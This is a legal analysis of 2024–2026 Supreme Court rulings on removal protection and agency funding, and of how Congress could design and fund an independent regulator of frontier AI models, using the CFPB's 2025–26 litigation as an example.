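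The decision rested on procedure. The Federal Reserve Act gives governors a fixed term and allows removal only for cause. In 1901 and 1903 the Court had said that officers with a fixed term must have notice and a hearing before being removed, and Roberts presumed that Congress wrote the act with that rule in mind. Trump therefore owed Cook an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline, though a written exchange would have been enough. A social media post reading "Cook must resign, now!!!" did not meet that standard. Trump can still try again with proper notice.

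The ruling on interim reinstatement may matter most in practice. Roberts found that courts had historically protected sitting officers during disputes over their title, so a judge may keep a governor in office if she otherwise qualifies for a preliminary injunction. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reads this as a rule for removed officers generally, provided they can show that their removal was probably unlawful. Cook kept working during the ten months when Rebecca Slaughter was mostly shut out of the FTC. An official who falls within an exception can therefore hope to keep the job during and after the lawsuit.

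Only Justice Thomas argued that the Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal was unconstitutional, and Roberts answered him with the history of the first two national banks. In 1791 the First Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States, which the government partly owned but whose directors answered only to private stockholders. Alexander Hamilton thought this essential, because even a suspicion of political manipulation would damage the bank's credit. Congress chartered the Second Bank in 1816 and let the president appoint five of its 25 directors. Roberts conceded that the Federal Reserve is more powerful than either bank, but thought it followed the same principle, that politicians should not interfere with monetary policy.

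Thomas replied that the early banks were corporations with no sovereign power and did not set monetary policy or regulate other banks. The Federal Reserve Board, by contrast, writes rules for commercial banks, fines them and bans individuals from the industry, and its architects modeled it on the German Reichsbank. He accused the majority of contradicting itself, since *Slaughter* gives all executive power to the president and *Cook* lets a board exercise some of it independently.

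Justice Barrett, who had joined the majority in *Slaughter*, also saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings. She asked whether all of the Federal Reserve's regulatory powers are connected to monetary policy, whether the unconnected ones survive only because they already exist, and whether history might justify other exceptions. She objected mainly that the Court had decided a question that the government had waived and neither side had briefed. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Gorsuch, thought the Court should have issued a brief order the previous autumn and left the hard questions to the lower courts.

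The Federal Reserve governors' constitutional protection is safer than the 5–4 vote suggests. Five justices upheld it, Thomas rejected it, and the other three dissenters did not say how they would decide. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official quoted by News From The States, still called the ruling "cold comfort" because of the close vote and the narrow procedural grounds. Justice Kavanaugh's concurrence gives a practical reason for the exception to last, that doubt about the Federal Reserve's status could unsettle the world economy, but that argument would not apply to a new agency.

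### Whether an AI regulator could use it

The majority's reasons for an independent central bank fit frontier AI fairly well. Roberts wrote that governments often favour short-term gains over long-term growth, and a president might want a popular model on sale before an election and leave its risks to a successor. If the public suspected that the White House had arranged an approval, it would not reassure them. A drafter could put both points in the example commission's charter, give the commission a budget outside Congress's control, and argue that it needs the same protection as the central bank for the same reasons.

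The argument would probably fail, because the majority did not uphold the Federal Reserve's protection on policy grounds alone. In *Slaughter* the same Chief Justice rejected the idea that Congress may protect officials whenever it has good reason to. The Federal Reserve was different because it descended from banks that the founding generation had set up. The Congressional Research Service concludes that courts judging other agencies may also look for founding-era analogues, and counts *Cook* as the only exception so far.

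Congress could instead give the work to the Federal Reserve itself, much as it placed the CFPB in the Federal Reserve System in 2010, but that might not protect it. Roberts upheld the Federal Reserve with its existing enforcement powers, but in a footnote he declined to suggest that Congress could give it further regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". Approving a chatbot or ordering its withdrawal has almost nothing to do with monetary policy. The Federal Reserve can presumably go on supervising how banks use AI models, since that is part of supervising banks, but this would give it no say over whether a developer may release a model.

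The remaining hope is to find a founding-era body that resembles an AI regulator. Sotomayor and Slaughter offered three early boards as evidence that Congress had once tolerated some independence. The Supreme Court majority found that the president could remove the members of each of them:

- The commission that settled the states' Revolutionary War debts consisted of presidential appointees, and its statute put no limit on removal. Hamilton did call its members "distinct and Independant", but Roberts pointed out that he meant independent of the Treasury.
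- The Sinking Fund Commission consisted mostly of cabinet secretaries, whom the president could dismiss at any time.
- The Mint Board also consisted mostly of cabinet secretaries. It is the nearest of the three to an AI regulator because it tested things. Under the Coinage Act of 1792 its members met each year to watch an assay of sample coins and check that they contained the proper amount of gold or silver. But the coins were the government's own, and the only member whom the president could not dismiss from his main job was the Chief Justice.

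Precedents are scarce because the early federal government did little to regulate private products. The states were responsible for inspecting goods, and the Constitution mentions their "inspection Laws". Congress's first serious attempt to make a private technology safer is usually dated to 1838, when it required inspections of steamboat boilers. District judges appointed the inspectors, which is a precedent for keeping technical appointments away from the president. But a developer's lawyers could easily distinguish it, because it came half a century after the founding and appointment by a judge did not protect an inspector from dismissal.

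### Bodies that only investigate and report

The best legal basis for protecting some of an AI regulator's powers comes from *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). Congress had created the Federal Election Commission and let its own leaders choose four of the six voting members. The Supreme Court held that such a commission could not write binding rules or sue to enforce the law, because only officers appointed under the Constitution's procedures may do that. But the commission could collect campaign reports, publish them and conduct investigations, because Congress could have given those tasks to one of its own committees.

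Roberts cited this passage in *Slaughter* as proof that not every office Congress creates comes with executive power. He listed other bodies Congress has chartered as examples, including the Boy Scouts of America, Georgetown University and a society of florists.

*Buckley* decided who may appoint the members of an investigative body, but a drafter needs to know whether Congress may stop the president from dismissing them. If congressional leaders appoint the members and the body belongs to the legislative branch, the president has no obvious claim to dismiss anyone, and *Buckley* gives direct support. If the president appoints them to a body in the executive branch, their for-cause protection depends on the one remark in *Humphrey's Executor* that Roberts left standing, about agencies with no executive power, and no court has yet tested it.

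The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills will cost, is an example of the legislative version. The leaders of the House and Senate appoint its director, and either chamber can remove him. An AI testing office on this model would be well insulated from the president, but its director would depend on the support of those two leaders and a majority in each chamber, and developers can lobby Congress at least as easily as the White House.

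*Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) limits what such an office can do. Congress had passed a law setting yearly deficit targets. If the government was about to miss one, the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, had to calculate the spending cuts and report them to the president, who had to order them. The Supreme Court struck this down because Congress could remove the Comptroller General by joint resolution, and so he could not carry out the laws. The Court held that interpreting a statute and deciding what it required was carrying out the law. It made no difference that Congress had never tried to remove a Comptroller General.

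Courts would very likely strike down a similar scheme for frontier AI, in which a congressional testing office rates each model and the statute forbids the release of any model rated as dangerous. Although the office would appear to be reporting facts, its rating would decide what a company may sell. The 1985 deficit law included a fallback in case its scheme was struck down, under which the report went to Congress, which could vote on the cuts itself. An AI statute could likewise send the rating to Congress for a vote, or send it to an official whom the president can dismiss and who must respond publicly within a set number of days.

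The legal status of bodies inside the legislative branch is also in dispute. Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, runs the Copyright Office within the Library of Congress. In May 2025 the White House fired the Librarian, Carla Hayden, who had appointed her. Trump named Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, to replace Hayden, and Perlmutter was told by email that her own position was terminated. She claims Trump objected to advice she had given Congress in a report on AI, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Supreme Court won't immediately let Trump administration fire copyright office head*.

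According to SCOTUSblog, the government argues that the Library belongs to the executive branch, so the president can dismiss the Librarian and the new Librarian can dismiss the Register. Perlmutter answers that the Library is not an executive agency and that Congress has treated it as part of the legislative branch. If she is right, Blanche was never validly Librarian and could not dismiss her. In September 2025, a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit found that her removal was probably unlawful and that she "does not exercise substantial executive power", according to IPWatchdog's *D.C. Circuit Says Perlmutter Can Resume Register Role Pending Lawsuit Against Trump* (2025).

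On 30 June 2026, the day after *Slaughter* and *Cook*, the Supreme Court let Perlmutter, the copyright chief, stay in office for now. Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job* (2026) reports that the two-sentence order did not decide whether Trump can remove officials at the Library. A federal judge then asked both sides for new briefs (Reid, 2026, *Slaughter, Cook, and Perlmutter*). The administration has since told the D.C. Circuit that *Cook* does not entitle her to remain in office during the case, according to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*.

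Perlmutter's case is harder than a testing office's would be, for two reasons a drafter can avoid. The president appoints the Librarian, which gave the White House a way to intervene. The Copyright Office also does more than advise. The Solicitor General says that the Register wields executive power in regulating copyrights, and the D.C. Circuit's finding that her power is not *substantial* may no longer be enough if the question is now whether an office exercises any. Congressional leaders should therefore appoint the head of an AI testing office, and the office should have no regulatory duties.

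Congress can also undo the arrangement by statute. In June 2026 the House passed a bill that would end the Library's supervision of the Copyright Office and make the Register a presidential appointee confirmed by the Senate, according to Techdirt's *library of congress* page. A Register appointed that way would have a much weaker claim to resist dismissal.

### Specialised courts

Congress has created some courts whose judges lack the life tenure that Article III of the Constitution gives ordinary federal judges. The Tax Court hears taxpayers' disputes with the government, and the Court of Federal Claims hears claims for money against the United States. Judges on both serve 15-year terms, and the law limits the grounds for removing them. At oral argument in *Slaughter*, the Solicitor General said that these courts posed a "different set of questions", and Roberts left those questions undecided.

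A drafter could create a similar court to hear developers' appeals against the example commission's penalties and withdrawal orders. Its judges would have a reasonable argument for protection from removal because they would start no cases, write no rules, and decide disputes between the government and a company instead of acting for the government. In *Wiener* (1958), the Court protected a body that only decided claims, and Roberts did not expressly overrule that decision.

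But he described its constitutional reasoning as a single brisk paragraph and classified the FTC's in-house decisions as executive. The Tax Court's history does not help much either, since it began in 1924 as an independent agency within the executive branch. The judges' chances are perhaps even.

Even a fully protected court would help only when political pressure leads the regulator to act against a company. It could overturn a withdrawal order that a president had demanded against a company he disliked. But if the president replaced the three commissioners who want to block a favoured company's model, and their successors approved it, the court could do nothing, because the developer would have no reason to appeal.

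### Officials who work under a removable head

The main precedent for protecting an inferior officer is *Morrison v. Olson* (1988). After Watergate, Congress provided for independent counsels to investigate senior officials. A panel of judges appointed them, and the attorney general could dismiss them only for good cause. The Supreme Court upheld this because an independent counsel had limited duties, limited jurisdiction and a post that ended when the investigation did. Later decisions narrowed this exception to the president's removal power. By the time of *Slaughter*, the Congressional Research Service reports, the Court described it as covering inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority.

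*Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010) concerned a board that regulates auditors. The SEC could dismiss the board's members only for serious misconduct, and the Court assumed that the president could dismiss SEC commissioners only for cause. The Court held that two layers of protection between the president and the board were too many, and gave the SEC power to dismiss the members at will.

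Oddly, *Slaughter* gives the head of the testing laboratory a better argument for removal protection under this rule, at least on paper. The president can now dismiss the example commission's members at will, so if they could dismiss the laboratory head only for cause, there would be just one layer of protection, as in *Morrison*. But *Slaughter* left the status of inferior officers open, and the Congressional Research Service also asks whether the president could bypass the commission and dismiss the laboratory head himself.

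Whether the laboratory head can be protected from removal would probably depend on her duties. If she runs tests and reports the results to the members, her work is narrow and technical and arguably involves no policy. If a developer needs her signature before it can release a model, she exercises power over a private company, which makes her protection doubtful. The statute should let the commission, rather than the president, appoint her, because courts have long presumed that the power to appoint includes the power to remove unless Congress says otherwise.

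Protection of this kind slows a president down more than it stops him. In 1973 President Nixon wanted the Watergate special prosecutor, Archibald Cox, dismissed. The attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than do it, and the next official in line dismissed Cox. A president who can replace the example commission's members could eventually find three who would see cause to dismiss the laboratory head, but they would still have to publicly state a cause that could survive in court.

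Civil service law would protect most of the example commission's engineers from removal. The Court has not directly questioned that protection, but the Congressional Research Service warns that it rests largely on the Court's nineteenth-century opinions about inferior officers, so a ruling against the laboratory head's protection could weaken the engineers' too.

### The example commission's powers, one by one

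The table sorts the example commission's work by whether Congress could protect the people doing it from dismissal at will. The confidence ratings are estimates of how the present Supreme Court would rule. The entries for testing, the incident database and research assume that a separate body does this work and has no other powers.

| Power | Can Congress protect the officials? | Confidence | Main reason |
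|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release approval | No | Very high | It decides whether a private company may act |
| Binding rules | No | Very high | *Slaughter* classes rulemaking as executive |
| Penalties | No | Very high | The FTC's penalty orders are a close match |
| Withdrawal orders | No | Very high | They enforce the law directly against a company |
| Model testing that only informs others | Probably | Moderate; higher if Congress appoints the testers | *Buckley* allows investigation and reporting |
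| Model testing that decides whether a model may be released | No | High | *Slaughter*, and *Bowsher* if the testers answer to Congress |
| Incident database | Probably | Moderate to high | Receiving and publishing reports was among the tasks *Buckley* allowed |
| Research | Yes | High | It exercises no power over anyone |

An incident database is the closest match to the precedent, because the Federal Election Commission also received reports that the law required people to file. Congress could require developers to report serious incidents to the database. The statute would have to define what counts as an incident, since a body that could widen the definition would be writing binding rules. If a developer failed to report, the Justice Department or the commission would have to bring the case.

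The same problem affects model testing. A protected testing body could ask for access to a model, and Congress could require developers to provide it, but if a developer refused, enforcement would depend on officials under the president choosing to act. A testing body in the legislative branch might use subpoenas, as congressional committees do. Subpoenas work well for obtaining documents, but they have never been used to obtain weeks of technical access to an unreleased model.

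The example commission gives all of these powers to the same five members, so the president could dismiss all five, and they would lose control of the database and the laboratory. Roberts exempted only agencies with *no part* of the executive power, so a testing body would lose its claim to protection if it had even the power to fine. To protect the fact-finding work, Congress would have to split the commission into a regulator under the president's control and an independent fact-finding body.

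The fact-finding body's charter should spell out the protections that the governors had to win in court. *Cook* derived notice, a hearing and the high threshold for cause from two words in the Federal Reserve Act, and the threshold depended on the Fed's history. The new body should have its own list of causes, a written notice procedure with deadlines, and an express right to go to court and to stay in office until the court rules. Congress has written notice and hearing requirements into dozens of other statutes, so the drafting is easy. It is less certain that a court would enforce the right to stay, since Thomas denied that judges have any power to keep a dismissed officer in place and the administration is still contesting the point in Perlmutter's case.

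## Choosing a source of money outside annual appropriations

The removal rulings of June 2026 did not limit how Congress may fund a regulator. The Supreme Court upheld the CFPB's standing funding in 2024 and, in 2025, a levy on telecommunications carriers that has no fixed ceiling. Congress could therefore give the example commission its $200 million a year without an annual vote. Such funding is better protected legally than politically. In July 2025, little more than a year after the CFPB won in court, Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by nearly half.

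### What the yearly vote is worth

The Constitution's Appropriations Clause allows money to leave the Treasury only under "Appropriations made by Law". Congress passes those laws one year at a time for most agencies. It can raise or cut an agency's total, move money between activities or forbid spending on a particular rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2026). If an appropriations act barred the example commission from spending money on pre-release reviews, the reviews would stop, even though the law requiring them stayed in force.

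A yearly appropriation runs out, so either chamber of Congress can also leave an agency without money by refusing to pass the next one. With standing funding, opponents have to pass a law to stop the money, which takes both chambers and either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto.

OMB edits agencies' budget requests and normally apportions the money Congress appropriates. This means releasing it in instalments that the agency may not exceed. Congress exempted the CFPB from these controls. Under the U.S. Code's *Funding; penalties and fines*, the bureau's director sends OMB copies of its financial plans but does not need OMB's consent, OMB may not apportion the bureau's money, and the House and Senate appropriations committees may not review it.

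### How the CFPB's formula works

The director sets the amount for each year or quarter, taking into account what the bureau has left over. The Federal Reserve's board must transfer that amount from the Federal Reserve System's "combined earnings", a phrase whose meaning later caused a separate dispute. The yearly cap is a fixed percentage of the System's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted every year for growth in the pay and benefits of state and local government workers.

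The cap is a percentage of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, which were $4.98 billion, so the Federal Reserve cannot change it by spending more or less today. The 2010 law set the percentage at 10 for fiscal 2011, 11 for fiscal 2012 and 12 from fiscal 2013 on. Twelve percent is $597.6 million, and by fiscal 2025 yearly adjustments had raised that by about 38 percent, to $823 million. The 2025 law cut the percentage to 6.5, the figure in the current U.S. Code. That is $323.7 million, or about $446 million with the adjustments through fiscal 2025. The cap for fiscal 2026 is about $467 million.

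The bureau had usually drawn less than its cap allowed. In fiscal 2024 it took $729 million under a cap of $785 million. But Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Faces Cash Crunch as Trump's New Funding Cap Takes Hold* reported that when the cut to its cap became law on 4 July 2025, the bureau had already taken $494 million for fiscal 2025. This was $48 million more than the new cap allowed, so it could not ask for more until October.

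Republicans made the cut through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass tax and spending changes by a simple majority. *What's Next for CFPB After Big Beautiful Funding Cuts* (Mogilnicki and Bartholomew, 2025) points out that this protected the cut from a filibuster, which usually takes 60 votes to end. The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee first proposed a cap of zero. The Senate parliamentarian advised that this broke the Byrd rule, which bars provisions from reconciliation bills if their effect on the budget is merely incidental, and the chairman settled on 6.5 percent. The House had voted for 5 percent with no credit for past pay growth, which would have left the bureau $249 million.

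An amendment to remove the cut failed because it violated a budget rule that only three-fifths of the Senate could waive. A simple majority could therefore cut the money, but removing the cut from the bill required 60 votes. In January 2026, Representative Maxine Waters's *Amendment to Division A of the Financial Services and General Government* (2026) proposed restoring the 12 percent cap, but the cap in the Code was still 6.5 percent that August.

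### The constitutional challenge

A 2017 CFPB rule limited payday lenders' further attempts to withdraw money from a borrower's bank account after two had failed. Two trade associations sued, arguing among other things that the bureau was spending money Congress had never appropriated. The Fifth Circuit (2022), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, accepted that argument and threw out the rule.

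The court objected most to what it called "double insulation". Congress did not vote on the bureau's money, and the money came from the Federal Reserve, which also operates outside the appropriations process. The bureau could keep unspent money indefinitely in a fund its director controlled. In the court's view, the Appropriations Clause obliges Congress to keep control of spending, and Congress may not give up that duty. The judges thought *Seila Law* had made the problem worse, because once the president could dismiss the director at will, the executive had both the enforcement power and the money.

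That last argument would now apply to almost every regulator, because *Slaughter* lets the president dismiss commissioners too. If it had prevailed, a drafter could not safely combine removable leaders with standing funding. But the Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit by seven votes to two in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association of America* (2024).

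Justice Thomas, for the majority, held that an appropriation needs only a specified source of public money and a designated purpose. The CFPB's statute names both, the Federal Reserve's combined earnings and the bureau's expenses. In support he cited dictionaries from the founding period, English and colonial practice, and the early Congresses:

- Congress's first yearly appropriations act, in 1789, granted sums "not exceeding" set amounts, such as $137,000 for the War Department. The executive could spend less. In 1803 Congress provided up to $50,000 for gunboats, and President Jefferson reported that he had not spent it because the situation on the Mississippi had calmed.
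- Customs collectors lived on fees and commissions. They charged $2.50 for the entry of a ship of 100 tons or more, and those in the largest ports kept half a percent of what they collected.
- The Post Office paid its costs out of postage, year after year, without a new vote.

The Constitution also limits army appropriations to two years. Thomas inferred that Congress may make longer ones for other purposes, and Justice Kagan, joined by three others, added that Congress never stopped doing so. By 1880 there were 138 standing appropriations, and by fiscal 2022 nearly two-thirds of the federal budget needed no periodic vote.

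Justice Alito, joined by Justice Gorsuch, argued that "appropriation" was a term of art whose meaning came from Parliament's long struggle to control the Crown's money. He thought the clause required real legislative control over the source and use of government money. No earlier agency had combined all the CFPB's features: permanent funding, a director who chose the amount, money from another self-financing body, and the power to keep and invest what it did not spend. He wrote that the bureau enjoyed "a degree of financial autonomy that a Stuart king would envy". He argued that the early Post Office and Customs Service were poor comparisons because they had narrow tasks, charged fees that Congress had fixed in detail, and sent their surpluses to the Treasury.

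Alito was right that the founders' examples were smaller and more constrained than the CFPB. Thomas answered that these differences don't affect what the word "appropriation" means, and that the dissent never offered a rival definition. Thomas had the stronger argument on the text, but his reading leaves the clause with little force. The government conceded at argument that under its reading an agency could draw all its money from private sources, and Alito noted that the majority's definition requires no upper limit on the amount.

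The ruling settled only what the Appropriations Clause requires. Thomas noted that there "may be other constitutional checks" on how Congress creates and funds an agency. One is the nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from handing its lawmaking power to anyone else. A levy raises that issue more directly than the CFPB's transfers, because the agency takes money from private companies and may decide how much.

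### Levies whose size the agency sets

The Supreme Court answered that question a year later, in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Since 1996, interstate telecommunications carriers have had to pay into a fund that subsidizes service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Congress did not set the amount they pay. Each quarter the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) divides the fund's expected costs by the carriers' expected revenue, and every carrier pays that fraction of its own revenue. For the first quarter of 2022 the fraction was 25.2 percent.

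Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, argued that these contributions were taxes, and that a tax law must contain a definite limit, such as a dollar cap or a fixed rate. Justice Kagan, writing for six justices, rejected this argument. The Court had twice refused to create a special rule for laws that raise money, and had held in 1989 that it makes no difference whether the charge is a tax or a fee. Requiring a numerical limit would also be a poor test, since it would allow a law with an enormous cap but strike down one with tight written standards. The requirement would have put in doubt the laws that let bank regulators collect assessments without a cap.

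The Court instead applied its usual test of whether Congress gave the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The law required the FCC to collect contributions "sufficient" to support the subsidies. Kagan read "sufficient" as both a floor and a ceiling, so the FCC must raise what the programs need and no more. The ceiling was a real limit because the law also specified whom the programs should serve and what kinds of service they could pay for. Gorsuch dissented, joined by Thomas and Alito. He considered such a limit closer to a "blank check", according to SCOTUSblog, and noted that the amount collected had varied dramatically over the years.

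An AI levy needs the same two elements. "Sufficient to carry out this Act" would be a weak limit if the act let the commission do whatever it thought useful about AI, so the statute should list what the levy pays for, such as reviews, testing, the incident database and enforcement. A dollar cap would also be prudent, though the majority does not require one. Thomas accepted the CFPB's capped funding but would have struck down the FCC's uncapped levy, so a cap might win his vote. It would also answer the main complaint in Gorsuch's dissent. But a cap gives a later Congress a single number to change, as the CFPB's 12 percent cap did.

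The Constitution requires bills for raising revenue to start in the House, so a cautious drafter would start the levy bill there. The bill must also let the commission keep and spend what it collects without further appropriation. Otherwise the money would go to the Treasury's general fund, and the commission would have to ask Congress for it every year. The SEC, for example, collects fees on securities trades, but Congress still sets its budget.

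### Four sources for an AI regulator

The table compares the sources by what an opponent would have to do to cut them.

| Source | What a hostile Congress must do | What a hostile president can do | Main weakness for an AI regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly appropriations | Nothing; one chamber can let the money lapse | Ask for less, release it slowly, veto the bill | Developers can lobby against it every year |
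| Levy on developers | Pass a law | Have his commissioners set it low | A few firms pay most of it |
| Transfer from another body | Pass a law | Have the agency's head ask for less | It depends on the other body's finances |
| Multi-year fund | Pass a law taking back the unspent money | Spend it slowly | It runs out on a known date |

Yearly appropriations give the least protection, but they suit the commission's first year or two, before it has defined which revenue the levy covers and sent out bills. The CFPB had a similar problem, and until it opened in July 2011 it was funded by transfers whose amounts the Treasury Secretary estimated.

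Fees have the longest record. The law lets the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charge banks whatever is "necessary or appropriate" to carry out its work, an authority that Kagan traced to 1875. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the National Credit Union Administration, the Farm Credit Administration and the Federal Housing Finance Agency also charge the institutions they insure or supervise. Even Alito accepted that an agency may charge those who use its services or whom it regulates, and he faulted the CFPB for charging neither group. A levy on frontier developers to pay for reviewing frontier models is therefore easier to defend than the CFPB's funding was. Sending any surplus above a set reserve to the Treasury would remove another of his objections.

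A transfer would have to come from a public body with its own earnings, and no public body connected with AI has earnings like the Federal Reserve's. It would also expose the commission to that body's financial problems. The Federal Reserve has run at a loss since fiscal 2023, and opponents of the CFPB have used that to argue that the Federal Reserve had no earnings to transfer.

A multi-year fund would give the commission a single large sum at the start. Seven years at $200 million a year comes to $1.4 billion before inflation. Kagan cited appropriations that lasted two and five years as routine examples, and the Constitution limits the length of appropriations only for the army. The money would last through several elections, but Congress might be tempted to take back a large unspent balance. In April 2025 the CFPB had about $350 million in reserve, and the bill the House passed that May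 would have moved roughly $338 million of it to the Treasury, though that provision did not become law. OMB would also apportion the fund unless the statute forbade it.

### An invented levy in numbers

The figures in this example are invented. The example commission needs $200 million, and developers earn $100 billion a year in covered revenue, meaning revenue from frontier models that the statute counts for the levy. Using the FCC's method, the commission divides its costs by that revenue:

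$200 million ÷ $100 billion = 0.2 percent

A developer with 40 percent of the revenue earns $40 billion from these models and owes $80 million. A smaller one that earns $15 billion owes $30 million.

Suppose the largest developer leaves the base. It might train its next models just under the computing threshold that defines a frontier model, or win a court ruling that the law does not cover it. Covered revenue falls to $60 billion. If the rate floats, it rises to 0.33 percent, and the smaller developer's bill goes from $30 million to $50 million although its business has not changed. If the statute fixes the rate at 0.2 percent, the other developers pay the same as before, but the commission collects only $120 million, 40 percent less than its budget.

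A floating rate protects the commission better, but the developers who stay would have reason to complain to Congress. Charging each firm on its previous year's revenue would give the commission a year's notice when a firm leaves. A reserve of $100 million, half a year's budget, would cover an $80 million yearly gap for 15 months, enough time to adjust the rate in steps.

The revenue the commission would lose if one firm left also gives that firm influence over it. The lenders' lawyers argued in the CFPB case that people who pay an agency's fees can restrain it by declining to buy its services. Thomas replied that this had nothing to do with the meaning of "appropriation", but it does matter to a regulator whose largest payer supplies two-fifths of its budget. The OCC can spread its costs over many banks, while there are only a handful of frontier developers. A compulsory levy is still safer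 than letting developers hire their own evaluators, because a developer that dislikes a test result cannot take its payment elsewhere. But the commission should have no power to decide who must pay the levy, since it could then exempt a firm as a favour.

The cap should rise with an index that reflects the commission's costs. The CFPB's cap, which is tied to the pay of state and local government workers, rose by about 38 percent in 12 years, or 2.7 percent a year. At that pace, the example commission's $200 million cap would reach about $275 million over the same period. Testing frontier models takes a great deal of computing power, and its cost could grow much faster than those workers' pay.

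### Protection from Congress and from the president

Funding outside annual appropriations protects a regulator best when only one chamber of Congress is hostile to it. In the 2017–18 Congress, for example, the House passed a bill that would have put the CFPB on yearly appropriations, but it never became law. The cap on the bureau's funding rose every year from fiscal 2013 to fiscal 2024. It fell only when one party held the House, the Senate and the presidency, and could use reconciliation.

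A levy might hold up somewhat better in reconciliation than the CFPB's transfers from the Federal Reserve. Cutting those transfers reduces the deficit, because the Federal Reserve eventually sends the money it keeps to the Treasury. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the saving at $2 billion over ten years. Cutting a levy and the spending it pays for by the same amount would not change the deficit. Congress could still save money by cutting the spending and continuing to collect the levy. A clause limiting the levy to what the commission may spend would make that harder, though the same bill could repeal the clause.

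None of this does much to stop a president who wants the regulator to do less. Thomas answered the complaint that the CFPB sets its own budget by noting that it can only choose to draw less than the cap, but that choice is all a hostile president needs. Alito pointed out that after *Seila Law* a president could threaten to dismiss the director unless the director requested the sum the president preferred. Mick Mulvaney, an acting director who agreed with the president, had already requested nothing for the second quarter of fiscal 2018 and drawn on the reserve instead, which fell by $120 million over the year. In February 2025 Russell Vought, also as acting director, declined to request more money. Vought was also OMB's director, so the clause freeing the bureau from needing OMB's consent could not protect it.

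The president could also remove at will the commissioners who set the example commission's levy. The word "sufficient" would give the staff or the public a legal argument against a levy of almost nothing, since the Supreme Court reads it as setting a minimum as well as a maximum. A stronger safeguard is to write the $200 million and its index into the statute as the amount the government must collect, so that nobody has to request it.

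Funding outside annual appropriations also has a drawback that it did not have before *Slaughter*. Yearly appropriations let Congress order an agency to spend money on particular work. If the president controls the commissioners and Congress no longer votes on their budget, Congress loses one of its main ways to insist on more testing. The case for a levy is therefore stronger for a separate fact-finding body, whose head the president could not dismiss for spending the full amount. That body should not set or collect the levy, since any power over companies would put its head's protection from removal at risk. Congress can fix the formula in the statute and have the Treasury bill the companies.

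## Protecting the agency from a head who wants to close it: the CFPB in 2025 and 2026

At the start of 2025 the CFPB's founding statute was intact, and the Supreme Court had upheld its funding less than a year earlier. The bureau still came close to shutting down because the official in charge wanted it closed. The example commission would face the same danger if a president replaced three of its members with people who thought frontier AI needed no regulator.

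### Stop-work orders and layoffs

President Trump made Russell Vought, his budget director, the bureau's acting director on 7 February 2025. The next day Vought asked the Federal Reserve for $0 for the quarter beginning in April, saying the bureau could run on its reserves, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

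The National Treasury Employees Union (NTEU), which represents the bureau's staff, sued on 9 February with an employee association and several nonprofits. They alleged that Vought had told employees to stop all work immediately and stay out of the office, cancelled outside contracts, fired seventy people and closed the Washington headquarters. The 2010 law gives the bureau specific duties, such as keeping a database of consumer complaints and reporting on it to Congress. The plaintiffs argued that only Congress could release the bureau from those duties, and that Vought was abolishing the agency by leaving nobody to perform them.

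Judge Amy Berman Jackson, of the federal trial court in Washington, thought this argument would probably succeed. On 28 March 2025 she issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case goes on. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *D.C. Circuit sends CFPB restructuring dispute back to district court* (2026), it barred the bureau from carrying out mass layoffs that would prevent it from doing what the law requires, from dismissing employees except for individual performance or misconduct, and from destroying its records. The administration had planned to cut about 90 percent of the staff, leaving roughly 170 of 1,723 people.

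Jackson's injunction lasted much longer than the orders that put dismissed commissioners back in office that year. Those orders enforced a limit on the president's power to remove officials, and the Supreme Court soon suspended them. Jackson's injunction enforced the duties Congress had given the bureau and left the president free to choose who ran it. It was still in force in July 2026, more than fifteen months later.

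In August 2025 a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled that Vought could go ahead with the firings (Bloomberg Government, *Vought's Latest CFPB Plan Sent to Judge Who Halted Mass Firings*, 2026). The majority held that employees who lose their jobs must use the civil service's own appeals process, and that the other plaintiffs had not challenged any final decision a court could review. On that view, a court could review individual decisions but not the shutdown as a whole. The full D.C. Circuit then took the case and heard argument on 24 February 2026, and the injunction stayed in place.

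The bureau adopted a new layoff plan on 31 March 2026. It would keep about 556 employees, with some in every main function, including supervision, enforcement, rulemaking and consumer complaints. The bureau's leaders argued that this was enough to meet its legal duties. Press reports described the cut as two-thirds or about half, depending on whether they compared it with the old workforce or with the roughly 1,174 people who still worked there.

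Vought asked the D.C. Circuit to let him begin the cuts, or else to send the injunction back to Jackson and give her 45 days to reconsider it. On 19 June 2026 the full court refused to let the cuts begin and sent the injunction back to Jackson without a deadline. She may consider only what has changed since she issued it, such as the new plan, the bureau's finances and *Trump v. CASA*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision on how far injunctions may reach. The D.C. Circuit kept the appeal on hold, so it has not decided how far a president's appointees can shrink an agency without a vote in Congress.

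On 9 July the bureau and the union jointly asked Jackson to pause the dispute over the layoffs so that Brian Johnson, Trump's nominee for permanent director, could decide whether he wanted them if he was confirmed. Johnson is a Capital One executive and former deputy director of the bureau. Jackson agreed the next day and left the injunction in force, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB and NTEU jointly seek and obtain stay of litigation* (2026). The Senate Banking Committee voted 13 to 11 on 17 September to advance Johnson's nomination, according to Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026). If the Senate has not confirmed a director by 3 January 2027, Jackson's order in *National Treasury Employees Union v. Vought* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026) requires the parties to tell her on 4 January whether they think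 the pause should continue.

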